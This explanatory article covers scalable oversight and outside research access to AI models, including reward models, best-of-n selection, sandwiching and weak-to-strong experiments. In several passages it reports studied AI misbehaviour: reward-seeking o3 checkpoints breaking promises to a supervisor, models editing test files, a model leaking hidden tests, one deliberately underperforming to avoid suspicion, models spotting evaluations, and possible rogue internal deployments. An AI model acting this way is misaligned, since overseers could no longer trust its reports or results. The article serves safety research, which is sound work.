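# Scalable oversight and independent research access: two open problems on the AI industry's safety list

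## The 2023 list and the background to it

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it on 26 July 2023 with a joint statement. They pledged to coordinate safety research in areas such as "adversarial robustness, mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight, independent research access ..." (Anthropic, 2023). Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI reliably when its work exceeds what the supervisor can check unaided. Independent research access is the ability of people outside a developer to study its models on questions they choose and to publish the results. The founders defined neither term, but researchers use them in roughly these senses.

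The list has four other areas. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to inputs crafted to make it fail. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations a model performs by studying the numbers inside it. Emergent behaviours are abilities or habits that appear in a model although nobody designed them. Anomaly detection means spotting unusual inputs or behaviour.

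Independent research access is an unusual item on the list. Scalable oversight is a technical problem. Someone who invents a better way to supervise a model can test and publish it, and any developer can then adopt it. Access depends much less on invention. If a university group wants to examine the inside of a model that a company has not released, the company has to agree and find a way to keep the model from being stolen. Somebody also has to pay for the computing time and for the staff who answer the group's questions. Better engineering can ease the security problem, but it doesn't provide permission or funding.

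Neither problem was the founders' first priority in July 2023. They said they would focus strongly at first on a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and they set no budget or milestones for any of the six areas. They included independent evaluations among the Forum's core objectives but did not say who would carry them out or what the evaluators would be allowed to see.

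### Who could join

The founders opened membership to organizations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and are willing to contribute to joint work. They defined a frontier model as a large model that can do many kinds of tasks and is more capable than the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this definition excludes every model that already exists.

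The Frontier Model Forum later adopted a more workable test. Under the test on its *Our mission* page, a general-purpose model is frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. In December 2026, a model is therefore compared with those in wide use since December 2025 or earlier, so a company some months behind the leader can still qualify. In ordinary usage, the term more loosely means a general-purpose model at or beyond the most capable level yet reached.

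The conditions for members also became more specific. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a firm must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, have review processes that can delay or suspend a model's deployment, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. This last condition comes close to independent research access, but it sets no minimum for what outsiders can see.

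Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, bringing its membership to six. The Forum said at the time that both had to show they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures in their development process. A university or charity that only studies models cannot meet these conditions. Member companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board.

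The Forum's make-up drew comment from the start. Confino (2023), reporting on the launch for Fortune, quoted a commentator who feared that the industry would in effect help write lax policies, and who thought preventing such policies was more the job of policymakers than of the Forum. The Forum says it does not lobby.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a very large network of simple calculating units. The strengths of the connections between the units are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and a model given text learns to predict what comes next. This uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a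 base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but tends to continue a text rather than answer a question.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers may first train it further on chosen examples of good work, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's outputs and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model's final behaviour depends heavily on where the scores come from.

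One source is human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. People are too slow to judge every answer that a long training run produces, so developers use a limited stock of these choices to train a second model, the reward model. It takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, *r*. In a common version, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B is

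$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until its estimates fit the choices people made, then train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Some developers have an AI model make the comparisons in place of people, which is faster and cheaper but carries that model's mistakes into the scores.

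The language model learns what earns a high score, and the score is an estimate of what human or AI raters would prefer. If the raters cannot spot a gap in a proof, they may choose it over a sound one, and the reward model will learn to give similar proofs high scores.

Developers do not need raters for some work. A computer program can score code by running it against tests, or score the answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with the known one. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where automatic checking is possible. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm,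 as when choosing a new research direction.

Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If the developer makes these steps visible, a supervisor can read them along with the answer.

### Checkpoints, evaluations and system cards

During training, a developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run the model as it was at that moment. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can find out when in training a behaviour first appeared. Because a model can have several checkpoints, two groups that both report testing it may have tested different versions.

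An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a typical one on 9 June 2026, on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and compared it with an early checkpoint of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 generally did better, and it completed some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could complete. It still sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. The results show a minimum level of capability, but METR could not establish an upper limit because it had too few tasks that were hard enough.

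The *International AI Safety Report* gives two other reasons for caution about evaluations. Systems often perform impressively in tests before release but less well in real conditions, which the report calls an "evaluation gap". Models also now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

A system card is a developer's report on a model, usually published at release, with evaluation results and a description of the safeguards. It is one of the main sources of information outsiders have about the model, and the developer decides what goes into it. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model, includes a summary of outside tests. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic had a chance to review and edit before METR signed off on the final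 version.

### Agents, internal deployment and public release

Developers release models in two main ways. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights and run or alter the model. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model and receive its answers.

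Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before release. Staff may use it to write code or run experiments, including experiments on the next model. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, test and safeguard most advanced models, especially those used internally. The report acknowledges that companies sometimes need to withhold information to protect trade secrets, and that this makes independent study harder. The commercial concern has some basis, since some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

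Two developments had made oversight and access more pressing by late 2026. One was the spread of AI agents, which are models with added software that lets them plan, use a computer and pursue a goal over many steps with little human involvement. METR tracks the progress of agents by their 50% time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time, with each task's length measured by how long it takes a human expert. A horizon of eight hours thus describes work that would take an expert eight hours, however long the agent itself needs.

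Estimates differ on how fast the horizon grows. The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence from before December 2025, gives a doubling time of about seven months for software tasks, while Newsroom America reports four months. In a year, the horizon would grow about 3.3-fold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one. At either rate, the amount of unsupervised work that a person has to check at the end grows quickly.

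The growth is uneven, though. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did less well on the open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests are small and particular, but they fit the pattern in training: models are strongest where a program can check the answer and weaker at work that calls for someone's judgement.

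The second development was that developers had stronger models in house than the ones they sold. METR's observations on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026, so Anthropic had a working version nearly seven weeks before METR published its summary on 9 November. Most outside researchers can study only released models, and by the time a model is released, the company's own staff may have been using a better one for some time.

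METR gained rare access to such models in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. The resulting pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered 16 February to 16 March. METR concluded that agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without any human knowing.

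## What scalable oversight means and why it is thought necessary

### Two meanings of the term

Researchers have used "scalable oversight" for two different problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used it for the older one, in which designers know how to get correct feedback but can't get it often, mostly because it takes too much time or money. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The designers want the user to be happy with the office after looking it over for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. These checks can mislead. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and set aside a stray phone, but a check for a clear floor would score it just as highly for throwing away both.

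Amodei and colleagues suggested studying scalable oversight as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, although researchers judge it on all of them. The agent has to learn which easily observed signs predict the real reward and when they stop predicting it. In one variant, it can request the real reward when that would be most useful. They proposed video games as a simple test, where an agent would get a few real rewards and otherwise rely on the score on the screen.

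*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a harder problem, that of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The supervision, which can consist of labels, scores or critiques, has to keep working once models reach roughly human level, including when a model knows things its supervisors don't or is deliberately misleading them. More time and money may not help, because someone who can't follow a proof in an hour may not be able to follow it in a month.

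The meaning shifted gradually, and Bowman and colleagues still credited the 2016 paper with the idea. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) contains both versions. It starts with designers' limited resources, then argues that with artificial general intelligence the issue becomes safety rather than human effort, because people will at some point be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), lists the cost of frequent evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as two sources of one problem. More recent definitions mostly follow Bowman. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses how to supervise training accurately when tasks are too complex for people to verify directly. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) describe weaker but trustworthy overseers supervising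 and constraining stronger systems. These overseers may be people, small models or groups of imperfect evaluators.

The older problem, a shortage of reviewers' time, can turn into the newer one, a judge weaker than the model it oversees. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) supposes that people, with enough help, could decide whether any single action by a very powerful model was acceptable. Checking every action this way would still cost too much, and checking only some could miss rare but serious failures. Developers therefore hand much of the judging to cheaper AI models, which are usually weaker than the models they judge.

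### How it differs from legal oversight, interpretability and monitoring

Laws and company policies often call for "human oversight". In the European Union's AI Act, for example, the phrase refers to measures that let a person follow what a high-risk system is doing while it is in use, and override or stop it. Such a rule gives someone authority over the system but not a way to know whether its work is correct, so a reviewer can comply by approving code they had no means of judging. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents, names approval fatigue (people tire of approving requests) and automation bias (they tend to trust the machine) as the typical weaknesses of systems that keep a human in the loop.

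Interpretability can give a supervisor evidence, but someone still has to decide whether the model's answer was good. Anthropic, for instance, monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning. The monitor found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of the episodes sampled, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

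Monitoring comes closest to scalable oversight. The DeepMind paper treats a judge in training and a monitor in deployment as two uses of the same kind of model. The judge's scores change what a model learns, while the monitor watches a deployed model and can raise an alarm. But Overman and Bayati also use the term "scalable oversight" for a method that works during deployment, overriding an agent's choice of action when enough weaker overseers object. The argument that the problem is serious, however, mostly concerns training.

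### The argument, step by step

The usual case for scalable oversight has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training makes a model do what its supervisor judges to be good.
2. On work that the supervisor cannot check, that judgement is sometimes wrong.
3. Training hard against a faulty judgement favours the work that it wrongly approves.
4. So better training can produce work that looks right and isn't.

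The argument holds even if a model only produces more of what scores well, without any intent to deceive.

### How far training follows the supervisor

The first premise roughly describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters' choices shape the scores, but it has exceptions. When a program scores the work, the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the individual answer. A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can also outperform those labels, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization, so a model doesn't always learn all of its supervisor's mistakes.

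Good scores also don't show exactly what a model has learned. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there, even though every score it had received in training was correct. A supervisor who trains a model therefore has much more influence over what it does in training situations than over why it does it or what it will do elsewhere.

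### When the supervisor's judgement fails

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes two ways human feedback fails. People make simple mistakes when they are short of time, attention or care, which the paper classes as a tractable problem. They can also give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extra time, which it classes as a fundamental one. The paper also warns that knowledge workers were increasingly passing their work to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of asking a human.

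Random mistakes do less damage than one might expect. Suppose raters pick the worse of two proofs 20% of the time, purely through carelessness. A reward model of the common type described earlier will learn that the better proof wins 80% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score lead of

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39$$

The better proof still scores higher, and collecting more comparisons makes the estimate more precise. But suppose the worse proof contains a hidden gap and reads more smoothly, so that raters prefer it 80% of the time. The same calculation then gives the flawed proof the lead of 1.39, and more comparisons only make that wrong estimate more precise. The argument therefore depends on raters sharing a bias. *Open Problems* predicts that human feedback on advanced systems will be biased in unknown ways, which would make the bias hard to correct for.

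A supervisor may be able to judge only some parts of a task. A reader who can't follow a long proof may still notice that its conclusion contradicts a known theorem. Some scalable oversight methods use this by directing the supervisor to the parts they can judge.

### What selection does with rare errors

The third premise is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Amodei and colleagues imagined a designer who notices that a cleaning robot's success usually rises with the amount of bleach it uses. If the designer then rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot might pour bleach down the drain, and bleach use would no longer be a good sign of cleaning.

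A small calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose 3% of a model's answers to a question are wrong but more persuasive than any right answer, and the other 97% are right. The model produces *n* answers independently, and a judge picks the most persuasive. The judge goes wrong whenever at least one of the misleading answers turns up, so

$$P(\text{wrong answer chosen}) = 1 - 0.97^n$$

With one answer, the chance is 3%. The table also has a column for a judge who detects half of the misleading answers, which leaves 1.5% that still deceive the judge.

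| Answers to choose from | 3% misleading | 1.5% misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 11% | 6% |
| 16 | 39% | 21% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% |

A judge who picked at random would have a 3% error rate regardless of the number of answers. The error rate rises to 95% because the judge tries to pick the best answer. Halving the number of misleading answers helps a good deal when there are 16 answers, but much less when there are 100.

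People use this procedure, known as best-of-*n*. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, about its model's attempts at a set of mathematics problems, says that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by people. Reinforcement learning goes further by adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more common and then drawing new ones. The share of misleading answers can then grow from one round to the next instead of staying at 3%.

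The example is pessimistic, though, because it assumes that a misleading answer always wins and that attempts are independent. Real mistakes tend to cluster. If 3% of questions led the model to the same persuasive mistake every time, and the other questions never did, the error rate would be 3% whether the model made one attempt or a hundred. Selection also helps when the judge can recognise a right answer. If a model is right only 10% of the time, 16 attempts would include at least one right answer in 81% of cases. How much harm selection does depends on how often the judge is fooled and how much the attempts differ, and both have to be measured.

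### An experiment on OpenAI's o3

A trained model might stumble on answers that its grader overrates, but it might also learn to work out what the grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, published in July 2026, presents a way to measure it. The paper uses "grader" to mean whatever automated process scores the model.

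A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers couldn't reliably tell the two apart by describing the grader in the prompt, since a capable model might disbelieve the description or recognise a test. Instead, they trained beliefs about the grader into the model under study by fine-tuning it on thousands of fictitious memos, news articles and academic papers written by an AI model.

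Each comparison used two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If *R* is how often a copy writes in a given style, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader for, leadership against}) - R(\text{grader against, leadership for})$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The two parties have to want opposite things, because when the researchers taught a model only one party's preference, it tended to assume that the others shared it, so a change in behaviour could have been an attempt to please any of them. They also ran the comparison with users in place of the leadership, and with invented EU rules on coding style as a control. They chose trivial styles, such as single or double quotation marks, so that the model would have no other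 reason to favour one.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints were more likely to side with the grader than the early ones. In comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, the gap changed little. So the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more obedient to any authority they had read about.

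The researchers then studied honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

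The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was taught anything about the grader, so the new belief didn't make it more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, and it then nearly always kept its word. That is good conduct, but it seems to have depended on what the model thought the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

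The researchers tested the method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three versions of an open-weight model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. On the other three evaluations, it failed for the version trained to please users, which scored slightly in the grader's favour. The researchers put this down to weak training of that version. The measure also rose sharply in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, from an average gap of 33 points in the grader's favour to 86 on one style of code.

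The main limits are that the rising trend comes from a single training run of one family of models, and that the tasks were mostly short and simple. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The researchers also had to revise their fake documents many times before the method worked, so a finding of no reward-seeking in a new model could mean that the documents had failed. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* says the paper found that production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, which is a broader claim than one run can establish.

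It is also unclear what safety training would have changed. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one reader expected safety training to make the model favor the leadership's preferences, but noted that the open-weight model, which had been through safety training, leaned toward the grader even before the researchers altered it. A reply conceded that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which would be better at spotting false information.

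The experiment supports the third premise of the argument about oversight. In this run, the model's behaviour also depended more on the grader as training progressed. If that holds generally, a flaw in the grader matters more late in training than early on, because the model is then better at acting on it. The study doesn't show how often a model in ordinary use exploits a real flaw that its developers have missed, since the researchers supplied the conflict themselves.

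### Other safeguards as a substitute

Some critics accept that supervisors make mistakes but doubt that scalable oversight deserves its own research programme. *Safetywashing* (2024) lists arguments on both sides, under a heading that calls them all dubious. The case for the research is that supervising superhuman systems requires scalable oversight by definition. The case against it is that anomaly detectors, lie detectors and AI forecasting could handle many of the same failures, and that getting very capable systems to do what people want may just be ordinary late-stage product development.

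The substitutes would help with some failures. A lie detector, if one worked, could catch a model that gives an answer it internally represents as false, but not one that has learned a persuasive mistake and treats it as true. An anomaly detector picks out unusual behaviour, so it would miss a mistake that has become common because training rewards it. The point about product development is partly right, since better supervision makes models more useful and companies therefore have a commercial reason to pay for it. But they have less reason to pay for finding errors that customers won't notice.

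### Whether checking is easier than doing

The most important objection to the need for scalable oversight is that people can often check work they couldn't have done. A completed sudoku takes a minute to verify, however long it took to solve. If most work is like that, supervisors can be far less capable than the models they supervise and still judge their work well.

Mathematics is the best case for this view, because a computer can do the checking. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software normally does the checking, since there are far too many steps for a person. Mathematicians have formalized the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean, introduced in 2013, is the most widely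 adopted program for this. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", the problem that mathematicians can't personally verify everything they rely on.

AI models can now write such proofs themselves. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes one such system, AxiomProver. A researcher enters a problem in ordinary language, the model translates it into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. In some cases the system has solved an open research problem in about 24 hours without help. The checker can be simple, and how persuasive the proof sounds doesn't affect the result, so the second premise no longer applies to the proof itself.

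A release by OpenAI shows the difference that checking proofs by computer can make. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to the mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long argument, but Lean would reject the proof at the step where the sign mattered.

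Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Xena looked at 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and found about 38, or 13%, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper. Anyone who saw only that the code had passed could easily believe that Lean had checked the conjecture. Xena therefore recommends running a few tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, and noted in November 2026 that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release.

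This leaves much less to judge, because a mathematician who compares a theorem's statement with its translation into code has far less to read than one who follows the whole proof. The comparison still takes expertise, because the translation relies on definitions that someone had to get right. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) consider AI remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally. They favour large-scale formalization, but warn that a hasty effort would waste resources at best and would more likely do lasting damage.

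Tests of computer code are a weaker check. They cover only the cases their author thought of, and a model may be able to tamper with them. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained two models on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues also cite METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a concealed set of tests. In another case they cite, an Anthropic model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". With an automatic check, the developer doesn't have to trust a rater's impression of the work, but still has to write a check that captures the goal and keep the model from reading or altering it.

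### Work that no program can check

Lean can check a mathematical proof, but no program can determine whether a research direction is promising or a policy proposal is wise, and much of what people would like AI to do is of this second kind. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR also found that models did less well on its more open-ended tasks.

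Checking work may also stop being much easier than doing it. Anyone who knows the rules can verify a sudoku from the finished grid, but someone judging a research plan has to think about the experiments it leaves out, and noticing those takes much of the knowledge needed to write a good plan. The results may take years, and if the project fails, it can be hard to tell a bad plan from bad luck. People can still rule out a lot of poor work, since they can spot a contradiction or an invented source without being able to write the plan themselves. However, a developer that rewards a model for passing such checks will get plans that avoid these errors but aren't necessarily good.

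For now, the gap gives supervisors some protection, because models are weakest at the work that is hardest to supervise. Experts can often still see that this work is poor, as METR's staff did when they judged none of the models' proposed evaluations useful. But developers have strong reasons to close the gap. Where no program can score the work, they will have to train on the judgement of people or other models, which is the situation the argument describes. The main proposals for improving that judgement are to divide a hard question into easier ones, give the judge an AI critic, or have two AI systems debate the question in front of the judge.

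## Testing whether a weak supervisor can manage a stronger model

Methods for overseeing models that are better than people are hard to test. If a group uses a new method to supervise a model on questions that nobody can answer, the group may feel sure of its verdicts, but no one can check whether they are right or whether another method would have done better. Researchers therefore study cases in which the supervisor is weak but someone else knows the answers and reveals them only at the end.

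### Experiments with an answer key

One way to test this is to choose supervisors who know less than the model and have experts check the outcome. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting doctors or the medical literature themselves. Once they are satisfied, doctors judge the result. If it is poor, the researchers revise the method and try again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, since nobody could judge a superhuman model the way the doctors judge this one.

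Experts can recognise the model's mistakes in a sandwiching experiment, but they may not be able to recognise a superhuman model's mistakes. Suitable tasks also become scarcer as models improve, because experts must clearly outperform the model on them. Mathematics offers fewer such tasks now that models solve open research problems.

Researchers can also make a capable judge weak by hiding information, for example by asking it questions about a story that only the AI systems have read. This is easy to arrange, but the judge's difficulty can be fixed by quoting the missing passage, which wouldn't help a judge who can see a whole proof but can't follow it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the benefit of debate in earlier experiments shrank when the judge could see the passage. Some of the benefit had probably come from finding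 evidence rather than from checking an argument better.

The cheapest option is to use a smaller AI model as the supervisor. Researchers can then run the experiment on any task with known answers, without recruiting anyone. But a small model may make very different mistakes from a person, and the results depend on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

### The first sandwiching test

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran the first sandwiching test in 2022. They simplified Cotra's design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of experts.

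The experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant parts. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion weights.

A data-labelling company recruited ten people, five for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The researchers excluded one person from each group for performing too well. On MMLU, that person scored 84% unaided, while the other four averaged 57%. On QuALITY, the figures were 89% and 49%. The exclusions fit the design, which needs weak supervisors, but they removed the people the model was least likely to help.

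| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, and their notes suggest how. Some asked about each possible answer separately, as a true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation in between to see whether the model contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up. They learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. These techniques work when a model's mistakes are inconsistent, but they would help less if it were consistently wrong or trying to mislead.

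Participants also became too confident. When the four people's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. A developer who trained a model only on answers supervisors felt sure of would still teach it many mistakes.

The researchers showed participants the correct answer after each question, which no supervisor of a superhuman model could have. This feedback seems to have made little difference to the scores, since accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work. But it spared participants the harder job of deciding for themselves when a method had become reliable.

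The experiment showed that sandwiching was practical with the models of 2022, on questions with one clear answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes a more demanding test, in which non-experts get a team of AI agents and a research problem that others solved only after the agents' training cutoff. Researchers could then vary how the teams divide and review the work, and see which arrangement reproduces the known result.

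### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took people out of the experiment. They worked at OpenAI and used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. For each task they followed three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor, and some of its labels are wrong.
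2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. This is the strong ceiling.

If the student only copied its supervisor, it would score no better than the supervisor did. The researchers measured how far it got beyond that point with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

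Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 78%. The student has gained 18 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.6. The student still makes 12 more mistakes per hundred questions than it would have made with correct labels. The PGR is also unstable when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling. If the ceiling were 62%, a single point would change the PGR by 0.5. The third step needs correct labels, so researchers can't calculate a PGR for work that nobody can check.

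It may seem odd that a student can outdo the only teacher it has. On yes-or-no questions, suppose the two disagree on a share *d* of the questions and the student is right in a share *q* of those disagreements. Then

$$\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy} = d(2q - 1)$$

In the example, the student could gain its 18 points by disagreeing with the supervisor on 30% of the questions and being right in 80% of those cases. For every hundred questions, it would correct 24 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes and add six of its own.

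Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the large model has already learned much of what the task requires. A model trained on millions of reviews can distinguish favourable ones from hostile ones, and the weak labels mainly indicate that this is the distinction to make. The supervisor's mistakes also seem hard to copy, since larger students agreed with them less often than smaller students did.

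This protection is limited because, with unlimited data, a student trained to match its supervisor would copy the mistakes too, and the PGR would fall to zero. The researchers saw signs of this when the student was much stronger than its supervisor. The student's true accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the first pass through the training data was complete.

The results varied a great deal by task:

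| Task | PGR with plain training | Best remedy tried |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A bonus for confidence raised it from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the weakest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some closely matched pairs | Training through models of intermediate size helped, especially for larger students |
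| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences, added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence bonus rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak label. It helped most when the student was much stronger than its supervisor and did slight harm when the two were close. The remedy for chess was a chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one. This chain helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all with preferences.

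The last row matters most for oversight because reward models predict people's preferences, and plain training did worst on that task. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They didn't train a chatbot against their reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage the remaining errors would do once a model began to exploit them.

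They also gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than the large models in these tests copied a small model's mistakes. The large models had also been trained on human writing about many of the test tasks, so they already had knowledge that could be drawn out. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out because no text demonstrates it.

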